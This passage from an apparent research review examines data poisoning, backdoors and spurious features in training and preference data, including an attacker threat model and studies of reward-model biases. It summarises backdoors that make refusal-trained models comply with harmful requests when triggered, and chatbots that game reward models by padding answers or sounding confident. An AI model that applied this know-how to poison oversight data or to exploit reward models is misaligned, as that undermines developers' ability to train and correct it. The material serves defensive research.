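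### Learning speed

Unlearnable data have almost the opposite effect over time from a grokking delay. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained the same kind of network on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each. They recorded how quickly each network's training loss fell below a fixed level and its peak accuracy on clean test data. Networks that learned their poison faster tended to have lower peak accuracy.

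The slower attacks gave the network time to learn some real features first. With one of them, accuracy peaked at 57.3 percent around epoch 8 and ended at 8.2 percent. A developer who saved the model at every epoch and kept the version with the best validation score would avoid most of that damage, even without knowing about the attack.

Early stopping protects a developer against many unlearnable data sets, but in a grokking run it would make a delay permanent, because the model generalizes poorly until late in training. Unlearnable data work when the model learns a false pattern quickly, whereas a delay requires it to learn the intended rule slowly. A spurious feature can cause both, as in the parity experiments of Qiu and colleagues, but studies of unlearnable data generally don't check whether the network would recover if training went on for much longer.

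Models learn some poisons slowly. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on ten data sets and poisoned five of them so that the models would treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. On thirteen tasks outside the training data, the models misjudged nearly all negative texts that mentioned him, while their ordinary accuracy was unaffected. They learned the poisoned examples later than the ordinary ones, and stopping training after two epochs cut the attack's success rate from 92.8 to 21.4 percent. The models probably learned this trigger more slowly than models learn an "unlearnable" pattern because the trigger was in only a few training examples, while an unlearnable pattern is in every one.

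The closest thing to a tested delay attack changes only the order of the data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) let an attacker choose the order of the CIFAR-10 photographs during the tenth epoch, then returned to random order. One ordering left accuracy 3 percentage points lower at epoch 100. The worst ordering they tried put photographs of only one class in each batch, which undid much of the network's earlier progress.

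They also tried attacks that continued throughout training. With one of these, a model that sorts news articles by topic reached 94 percent accuracy on the training data but only 57 percent on the test data, compared with 91 percent on the test data without the attack. That looks like the early part of a grokking run, but the experiment gives no evidence that test accuracy would recover later. The attack also adds no irrelevant features, so the result supports the general idea that a model can be slowed down through its data but doesn't show whether random inputs would do it.

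### Directions that clean data leave unused

Backdoors use irrelevant features in another way, which is easiest to see in a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If one input is zero in every clean example, its weight doesn't affect the predictions on those examples, so the clean data don't constrain it. An attacker can set the weight by adding a poisoned example in which that input is large, and can later change the model's answer by making the input large again.

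Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. If the clean data don't vary at all in the direction the poison uses, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one, so no amount of clean held-out data could reveal the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to see any training examples, but does need to know how many there are, how large they can be, and how the developer trains the model.

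The proof guarantees success only if the poisoned example is large enough, and the required size grows with the training set. An example that large might be easy to spot, although much smaller ones worked on real data. Peinemann and colleagues deliberately left detection out of their study.

An unused direction is a kind of spare capacity. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) links a problem's vulnerability to its memorization capacity, which is roughly a model's room to learn extra, wrongly labelled examples while still getting ordinary ones right. Some natural problems leave no such room, so no backdoor can succeed.

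Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out how strong a trigger must be in that case. They studied a single artificial neuron on simplified data with normally distributed noise. Let π be the share of one class that the attacker poisons and α the trigger strength needed for a given success rate. For small π, they found

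α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning

α ∝ π^(−1/4) with feature learning

If an attacker poisons 10,000 times fewer examples, the trigger must be 100 times stronger when a neuron's features are fixed, but only 10 times stronger when the neuron learns its features. This is because a neuron that adapts its features to the data can build a detector for the trigger, while one with fixed features can only shift its decision boundary slightly. In networks trained on real images, feature learning also needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned share. Accuracy on clean data hardly changes in either case, because the loss is proportional to the square of the poisoned share when that share is small.

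The required strength is also proportional to how much the clean data vary in the trigger's direction. This follows from the paper's formula, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse. If clean data vary ten times less in one direction than in another, a trigger there can be ten times weaker. Random bits in every record would therefore increase the strength a trigger needs in those inputs.

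Kumar and colleagues explained the end of a grokking delay as a change from fixed features to feature learning. If both accounts are right, a backdoor with a weak trigger might start working only around the time the network generalizes, but neither paper tested this.

### Deferred poisoning

Some poisoning attacks are designed to pass ordinary evaluation without using a specific trigger. In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues altered image data so that the trained model would do well in validation but make mistakes after very small changes to its inputs. For one network trained on a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 72 percent with or without the poison. By one measure, the smallest change that could mislead the poisoned network was about a third the size needed for the clean one.

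The attack was easier to notice in other tests. It lowered a different network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89 to 75 percent. When the researchers added random noise to the test images, the network scored 80 percent if trained on clean data and 45 percent if trained on poisoned data. A developer who had only the poisoned data would not know that 75 percent was low, but could discover the network's fragility by testing it with noise.

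This attack is hidden from evaluators, as a delay attack would need to be, but it doesn't delay anything. The model has already learned to classify ordinary images, and there is no particular reason to expect further training on the same data to make it less fragile. A grokking delay also differs from a backdoor that activates late in a model's use, for example after a certain date. Training has already implanted that backdoor, while a model in a grokking delay hasn't yet learned the intended rule.

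### How many examples an attacker needs

The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attack on a language model needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

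The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest models' training text but only 0.00016 percent of the largest models'. The formulas of Seddik and Seddik explain only part of this. Under those formulas, a poisoned share about 22 times smaller would require a trigger roughly twice as strong, even with feature learning, but the same kind of trigger worked at every model size.

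Souly and colleagues repeated the test on examples much closer to oversight data. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When the trigger was absent, the model still refused harmful requests.

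We shouldn't apply these numbers to a delay. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it, though further training on clean text did slowly weaken a similar backdoor. But every clean example helps teach the intended rule, and an attacker who wants a delay has to prevent that. The CIFAR-10 results are a better guide to this problem, and in them a fifth of the data was enough for the network to learn.

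How long these backdoors last is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor implanted in pretraining survives the full safety training a model gets before release.

### A threat model

Cinà and colleagues distinguish between developers who train on data from outside sources and those who pay someone else to do the training. A dishonest training contractor could simply deliver a bad model and would have little use for delaying generalization. The realistic attacker is therefore someone who supplies or processes data, such as a labelling company or an employee with access to its software. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors and that an attacker could infiltrate them, though how practical this would be is less well studied.

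| Method | What an attacker must control | Could it happen by accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Probably most or all records | Yes, if software adds random identifiers |
| A pattern tied to the label | Nearly all the data, or all of one class | Yes, if each class comes from a different source |
| A harmful order | The software that feeds data to the model | Yes, if nobody shuffles the data |
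| A backdoor | A few hundred examples in the language model tests | Rarely, since a trigger must repeatedly appear with the wrong behaviour |
| Deferred poisoning | The whole training set in the published tests | Very unlikely, since the changes need careful design |

To cause a delay that lasts longer than the developer is willing to wait but eventually ends, an attacker would also need to know the size of the data set, the starting model, the weight decay and roughly when training will stop. An attacker without this information could practise on a substitute model, as many poisoning attacks do, but the substitute would have to match the real run's timing as well as its errors. An attacker who only wants the model to fail needs less precision, and one who can implant a backdoor has an easier option with better evidence that it works.

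Careless data pipelines can cause some of the same damage by accident, since they can affect every record and some of the damage requires no skill. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a random pattern shared by all the photographs in a class was enough to stop useful learning, and differences between cameras or websites could create similar patterns. Shumailov and colleagues used single-class batches, which could also occur if nobody shuffled a file sorted by label.

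The software that prepares the training data usually prepares the held-out data too, so a pattern tied to the label would appear in both. Early stopping worked against unlearnable data because the test photographs were clean. When the held-out data contains the pattern, early stopping may select a model that has learned little else.

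## Whether language models show the same delay

Most of the delays described so far occurred in small networks that started with random weights and saw the same examples hundreds or thousands of times. A language model that learns from oversight data has already learned to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text during pretraining, and it usually sees each new example only a few times. Either difference could shorten the delay or remove it.

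### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

If pretraining has already given a model the core feature, later training only has to connect it to the label. A larger initial weight on the core feature also shortens the delay. With 360 nuisance features, Gning and Dohmatob's formulas give a delay of about 3,100 time units if that weight starts at 0.01 and about 800 if it starts at 0.5.

The experimental support comes from toy tasks. Xu and colleagues nearly removed the delay by copying features from a small network. They also cite a 2024 proposal by Furuta and colleagues to start from a network that has already generalized on a different task, which is closer to pretraining. But general-purpose text features did not remove the delay in their experiments, so pretraining probably helps only if it produces a feature that suits the intended rule.

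Pretraining also makes irrelevant features easier to learn. A pretrained model already recognizes dates, which may be why one date per review was enough to mislead Mateos Salles's film-review classifier. Pretraining shortens the delay only if it helps the model learn the core feature more than the irrelevant ones.

The number of passes over the data also matters. A model that sees each example only once can't have memorized the answers in the next batch, so its loss on that batch is effectively a held-out score. It may still learn slowly, as the parity networks of Barak and colleagues did on fresh examples, but without the gap between training and held-out performance seen in grokking.

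Fine-tuning offers less of this protection. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze et al., 2026) lists the number of passes in several published training recipes. Olmo 3 was trained with two passes over more than 2 million examples, DeepSeek-R1 with two or three passes, and LIMO with 15 passes over a small curated set.

### Ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model

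*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for a delay in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. It compared ten checkpoints (saved copies of the model) spaced evenly through pretraining. The tests covered mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry, with 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test examples for each.

OLMoE was trained on most of its data only about once, so Li and colleagues could not make the usual comparison of training and held-out accuracy on one task. Instead, they counted a training text as memorized from the checkpoint at which its loss fell below a threshold and then stayed close to its final value. They grouped training texts by that checkpoint, and test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly almost every time. They then paired training and test groups with similar content.

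They found no single point at which the whole model began to generalize. But in all four mathematics pairs they show, test accuracy jumped only after the loss on the paired training texts had settled, and the delay was longer for texts whose loss settled later. The model also had to memorize many more texts before its mathematics and code scores rose than before its commonsense and chemistry scores did.

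"Memorized" overstates how well the model knew the texts. In the checks on chemistry texts, the loss threshold ranged from 1.5 to 2.0, which means giving each correct next token a probability of about 14 to 22 percent. A model that could recite a text would be close to 100 percent. The jumps in the test groups also result partly from how the questions were grouped, because each group contains questions that the model began to answer correctly at the same checkpoint. Only the order of events is informative, and that order depends on how well the pairing matches texts to the questions they help with.

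Li and colleagues also found two internal measures that tracked test accuracy. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers call the main experts that a text uses in each layer its pathway. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the pathways of related texts became more alike, and each pathway changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Both measures can be computed from training data alone. The table shows their correlations with test accuracy across checkpoints.

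| Domain | Difference between pathways | Smoothness of each pathway | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

These correlations suggest that the measures may well track a rise in accuracy, but they are not evidence that the measures can forecast one. They cover only the checkpoints after accuracy in a domain had begun its lasting rise, and the paper's rank correlations have the values one would expect from about four to six checkpoints. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. Also, most models without experts have no pathways to measure.

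### Grammar in small language models

Before each test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoint for three epochs so that it would follow instructions. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the delay. They avoided the problem by testing grammar, which needs no fine-tuning.

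They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. Each pair has a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, for example with "this sketches" instead of "this sketch". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

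For each pair, the researchers picked out the shortest phrase that contained the error and the words needed to judge it. They called a pair exposed if either version of its phrase appeared word for word in the roughly 200 million tokens of training text. Exposed pairs stood in for training data and unexposed pairs for held-out data. The lag is the number of steps between reaching 80 percent accuracy on exposed pairs and on unexposed ones. The table gives the results for three runs of the 60-million-weight model.

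| Grammatical pattern | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" constructions | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

To test significance, Muckatira and colleagues split the same pairs at random 1,000 times, and these splits rarely produced lags this long. The average loss on web text fell smoothly throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss could not have told when the model learned each pattern.

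These lags are far shorter than the one Power and colleagues saw, which lasted almost a million steps. The six patterns were also selected from the 67 in BLiMP. The researchers dropped 19 that the model learned too early and 27 on which it never did well, among others. The study therefore shows that such lags occur but not how common they are.

It is also unclear how much memorization contributes to the lags. Phrases that appear in web text tend to consist of common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. Random divisions don't control for this difference in word frequency. A phrase also counted as exposed if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so some phrases may have first appeared after the model could already judge them.

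### A model that never generalized

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report a model that memorized its training problems and did not go on to generalize. They trained GPT-style models from scratch on sums and differences of single digits, written as characters. The training data contained 196 of the 200 possible problems and left out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. A model with 10.6 million weights got every training problem right but failed all ten attempts at each of the four missing ones. A model with 1,460 weights, at its best checkpoint, got all 40 attempts at the missing problems right.

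To check for grokking, Barron and White trained the large model for 1.5 million steps, which took about 24 hours. It still got 0 of 40. They conclude that memorization was a stable solution, although they describe the run as a one-off.

The run was probably too short to show this, despite the number of steps. Its learning rate was only 0.000001 and its weight decay was 0.1, so weight decay removed about one ten-millionth of each weight per step, or about 14 percent over the whole run. In the modular addition experiments of Truong and colleagues, the overall size of the weights fell by about 72 percent before the networks generalized. At Barron and White's settings, weight decay alone would need about 13 million steps to shrink the weights that much. Weight decay isn't the only route to generalization, but the result is weak evidence of what a longer or faster run would have done.

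The tiny model's success is also limited. On problems with numbers from 10 to 19, it got no additions right and fewer than 5 percent of subtractions, so it had not learned arithmetic in general. The experiment is a narrow test of generalization for every model, because there were only four missing problems and all involved the same two digits.

### Later gains in fine-tuning

The closest match to grokking in a large model is an experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on backdoor triggers. Each trigger was a string of random digits with a number in a fixed position, and the number determined which US president the model should act like. The researchers then tested the model on triggers for presidents missing from the training data. In some runs, accuracy on these presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second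 epoch, with no matching change in training loss. Other runs, with different random seeds, failed to generalize to these presidents.

GPT-4.1 had presumably learned the order of the presidents in pretraining, so it only had to learn which digits mattered. That may explain why the delay lasted an epoch or two rather than thousands. Even so, a developer who tested a successful run after one epoch would have concluded that the model had learned nothing general.

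In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. After one epoch, the model had improved a lot at mathematics, but its scores in some other areas had barely risen or had fallen. After eight epochs, its score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on a coding benchmark, from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on graduate-level science questions, and from 64.2 to 68.9 percent on following instructions. A test after one epoch would have underestimated how far the training generalized beyond mathematics.

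This differs from grokking because the other subjects were not in the training data, and Ren and colleagues did not show that the model had fitted its training data before the scores recovered. During the early dip, the model also gave very long answers that often pursued unproductive lines of reasoning. With this training, the model became less resistant to harmful requests even as its reasoning improved, so longer training is not a safe remedy for every apparent failure to generalize.

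Kopiczko and colleagues measured memorization directly, and their results look least like grokking. They trained each model for 51,200 updates but varied how often it saw each example. With one pass, Olmo3-7B predicted 76 percent of its training tokens correctly and averaged 17 percent on three reasoning benchmarks. With 16 passes over fewer examples, it predicted 98 percent of the tokens correctly and averaged 38.5 percent on the benchmarks. Once it had memorized everything, further repetition made no difference. Qwen3-4B got worse with more repetition, and its benchmark average fell from 29 percent with 8 passes to 12 percent with 128.

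In these runs, the gains came with memorization, not long after it. The comparison is imperfect because more passes meant fewer distinct examples, which could explain the later decline. Much of the gain for Olmo3-7B came from learning to finish its answers. It finished 24 percent of them after one pass and 89 percent after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may mostly draw out abilities the model already had. They also found that validation loss rose as benchmark scores improved, so a developer who stopped at the lowest validation loss would have missed most of the gain.

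### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens the answers that earn a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem with a reward for the right final answer. Its success rate on that problem approached 100 percent before step 100, but its average score on six mathematics benchmarks still rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. When they trained the model on a different problem instead, its average score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, more than half of the total gain.

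Wang and colleagues distinguish this from grokking because weight decay made almost no difference. That argument is weak, since Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay. A better reason is that the late gains depended on a term in the training objective that rewards varied outputs. Without it, scores hardly improved after step 150. Training with that term alone, with no reward for right answers, raised the score on one benchmark from 36 to 63 percent, which suggests that the training was drawing out existing ability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that training on a single logic puzzle improved a model on puzzles of the same type but hardly helped with others.

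The late gains also disappeared with more data. When Wang and colleagues used 1,209 problems, test scores began to fall before training accuracy levelled off. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a standard mathematics data set for 20 epochs. After epoch 5, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 percent, while its validation score stayed near 72 percent.

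### Irrelevant inputs

None of these studies appears to have varied the number of irrelevant inputs. Barron and White came closest when they mixed fifty sentences about capital cities into the arithmetic data. Their smallest model then failed on all the missing problems, but its overall accuracy on addition also fell to 31 percent, so it probably lacked the capacity to learn both. The sentences were also separate examples, unlike random bits attached to every input.

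In the GPT-4.1 experiment, most of the digits in each trigger were irrelevant. Repeating the experiment with shorter and longer digit strings would be a simple way to test whether irrelevant inputs delay generalization in a large pretrained model.

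## Irrelevant features in preference data and reward models

Preference data contains irrelevant features even when nobody plants them. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from open data sets in which raters chose the longer answer 56 to 63 percent of the time. Length, lists, bold text and agreement with the user are spurious features if the intended rule is to prefer the more accurate answer. An attacker could add others, since preference data can be poisoned like any other training data.

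Most research on these features measures what a model relies on at the end of training. These measurements can show that the model relies on a feature instead of the intended rule, but they provide little evidence about whether the feature delayed the model's learning of that rule.

### How the features get into the data

Some of these features reflect what raters like. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven data sets for such features without choosing candidates in advance. They turned both answers in each pair into lists of numbers, then used a small network called a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into a few recurring features. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. Headings, lists and bold text raised the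 win rate by 19 percentage points in data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote for one of two chatbot answers.

Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while raters in two other data sets disfavoured them. These are only correlations. Whether formatting is irrelevant depends on the intended rule, since a list can make an answer easier to use.

Differences between raters can help a developer find the intended rule. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can recover the features that all raters use. Recovering these features separates the intended rule from individual raters' quirks, but if every rater likes long answers, length will be among the shared features.

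Other features reveal which model wrote an answer. Some developers avoid the cost of rating by having a large and a small model answer every prompt and labelling the large model's answer as better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much such labels give away. Suppose the large model uses bold text in a share p of its answers and the small model in a share q. A classifier that looks only at bold text then picks the "better" answer with accuracy

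½ + ½|p − q|

If the shares are 90 and 30 percent, the accuracy is 80 percent, however many prompts the developer collects.

Curci and colleagues generated data with several pairs of models. The larger model's answer was longer in 81 to 87 percent of cases for Qwen and Gemma models, but in fewer than half for Olmo models. Formatting also indicated which model wrote an answer. On school mathematics problems, a classifier given formatting but not length scored 83 percent at telling the two models' answers apart for one pair and 100 percent for another, where chance is 50 percent.

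A model with about a billion weights lost an average of 0.1 points on four benchmarks when trained on data from a single pair of models, but gained 4.8 points when the data came from many models and an AI judge. Yet models trained on single-pair data matched their preference labels about 27 percent more often during training, so they had learned something that predicted the labels without improving their performance. Style may not fully explain the difference, because the two kinds of data also used different methods to choose the winner. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, average scores improved for three of the four models they trained.

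### A reward model with two features

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being preferred by a rater. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a feature that is the same in both answers has no effect.

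Suppose the score is a weighted sum of quality and length. The two answers in every pair differ by one unit in quality and one unit in length, and the better answer is longer in 80 percent of pairs. The table shows the weights the formula gives after training on unlimited data in three invented cases.

| Case | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, whatever its length | 1.39 | 0 |
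| Raters pick the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 60% when it is shorter | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Raters ignore length, as in the first case, but the model's own measure of quality is right for only 75% of pairs | 0.47 | 0.65 |

In the first case, the longer answer wins 68 percent of comparisons, but length ends up with no weight because quality already explains the choices. So a correlation between length and quality is not enough to make a fully trained model rely on length.

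Biased raters are enough to make a reward model score longer answers higher. In the second case, about 1.45 extra units of length make up for the loss of one unit of quality. The model still ranks every pair in this data set correctly, but a chatbot trained to maximize the model's score could raise it by padding answers.

The third case can occur even when the raters are unbiased. The longer answer is better in 80 percent of pairs, which makes length a better guide than the reward model's own measure of quality. The model therefore always picks the longer answer, and is wrong on the 20 percent of pairs in which the shorter answer is better. This may be the most likely way for length to displace accuracy in subjects where the reward model cannot check the facts.

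Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derived a general formula for such weights. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. When score differences are small, the change in the weights is

(2/β) · Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ is the average difference between the chosen and rejected answers on each feature, Σ contains the average products of those differences, and β controls how closely the chatbot must stay to its starting point. A spurious feature can gain weight because chosen answers have more of it on average or because it varies with quality. Moya and colleagues conclude that its weight is almost never exactly zero. The first case in the table is an exception because the two effects cancel.

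They also proved that collecting more data from the same source does not remove this reliance, because more examples only bring the model closer to the weights in the formula. In contrast, more data usually shortened the delays caused by nuisance features.

### Biases that remain

A model does not always use a feature that predicts the label in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in two text classifiers by editing suspicious patterns out of sentences while keeping the sentences' meaning. Of ten patterns that predicted the labels, one classifier depended on nine and the other on six. They also found spurious patterns in a preference dataset, but did not test whether a reward model used them.

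Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked. To measure length bias, they compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with concise right answers (171 words on average) and wordy right answers (477 words). An older model performed at chance when answers had ordinary lengths, but usually chose the right answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

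The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. To test whether the models favored agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models scored the user's answer above the correct one in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Scores also correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for individual models.

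Fein and colleagues removed some of these biases from a finished reward model. They averaged the model's internal activity over wordy answers and over concise ones, treated the difference as the direction representing length, and removed that direction from the model's activity on each new answer. In the older model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The same method failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other harm.

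These tests cover biases that researchers already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search for unexpected biases that found six possible ones in 50 pairs of answers. The six included preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Even after a reward model is corrected for length bias, a chatbot trained against it can learn to exploit other spurious features, which may be easier than improving quality. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this bias substitution.

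Researchers trained a chatbot with 3 billion weights to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token, using three penalty levels and four runs at each. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest. Over the same range, the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without a penalty did not cause these problems.

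Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and that reward models already score confident answers higher. The rise in confidence fits this explanation but is small compared with the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the chatbot less room to work out the answer. The experiment clearly shows that the penalty did harm, but it is less clear how much of that harm came from a shift towards confidence.

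They also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot detect the problem in general. In their construction, four different starting chatbots are trained against the same corrected reward model. The reward model's test scores are the same in all four cases, but each case has a different outcome, ranging from success to a loss of true quality. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train a chatbot against the reward model, or at least use it to select answers, and then measure other features as well as length. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all of this evidence.

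A broader correction might leave fewer biases to exploit. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppressed fewer than 2 percent of the neurons, choosing those most strongly correlated with several known biases. This reduced several biases at once without lowering benchmark scores. But they had to list the biases beforehand, so a chatbot might still exploit an unlisted one.

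### Teaching with ties

Moya and colleagues changed the data instead. They added ties, which are pairs of answers of equal quality that differ in a spurious feature such as length, and chose the winner of each at random. A model that prefers the longer answer in these pairs will be wrong half the time, so training pushes its weight on length towards zero. Ties put no direct pressure on the weight on quality, because the two answers are equally good.

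In the second case in the table above, making half of the training pairs ties would lower the weight on length from 0.90 to about 0.28 and raise the weight on quality from 1.30 to about 1.51. Making up for a one-unit drop in quality would then take about 5.4 extra units of length instead of 1.45.

The researchers tested the method on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the right choice, while features such as building age and lobby size correlated with it in training. The table shows accuracy after training.

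| Test data | Ordinary training | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen no benefit from the ties.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines which ties are worth using. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two answers. The paper's simplest method therefore picks the ties where a model trained without ties most strongly prefers one answer. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on hotels with reversed correlations was 92.1 percent, compared with 74.6 percent with 500 random ties.

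The second task in that paper is unusually close to real oversight data. It used pairs from a public safety data set, with the safe answer always labelled as better. The researchers inserted emojis so that the safe answer usually had more of them in training and fewer in testing. After training with 500 random ties, a pretrained model with a billion weights picked the safe answer in 59.3 percent of test pairs. With 500 selected ties, it did so in 68.4 percent. A small pretrained model can therefore rely largely on a meaningless symbol instead of a safety rule, even when some of its training data discourage this. The reported accuracies come from finished models, so they do not show whether longer training would have helped.

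Tie training also requires someone who can recognize when answers are equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the method, one commenter imagined raters who can judge only whether an answer looks good after a careful check. A respondent agreed that ties could make the model rely less on what looks good at a glance, but said they could not take it beyond what the careful check can judge.

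### Reweighting the pairs

A developer can also keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues did this for a reward model with 9 billion weights. They used RM-Bench, a test that has a short version, a detailed plain version and a detailed formatted version of each answer. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the less elaborate style in Hard pairs, while the styles match in Normal pairs. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models perform close to chance on the Hard pairs.

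Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's error on each part of the test. They then calculated weights that should make the model better on Hard pairs and worse on Easy ones, and retrained it with those weights. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Test pairs | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
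| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| All | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 45 to 17 points, so the model relied much less on style. But accuracy fell slightly on the Normal pairs, where style gives no help, so the model had not become better at judging content. The researchers also used RM-Bench to set the weights, so the gain on Hard pairs may overstate how well the method would work on biases that RM-Bench does not measure. A more detailed version of the method raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but raised accuracy on Hard pairs by only 10.2 points.

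The same weights also reduced the bias in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and worked partially in a model from another family. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the data rather than the details of one training run.

### Labels from a weaker supervisor

A model can also learn the intended rule first and lose it later, which is the reverse of grokking. This could happen when a strong pretrained model trains on labels from a weaker model that makes systematic mistakes.

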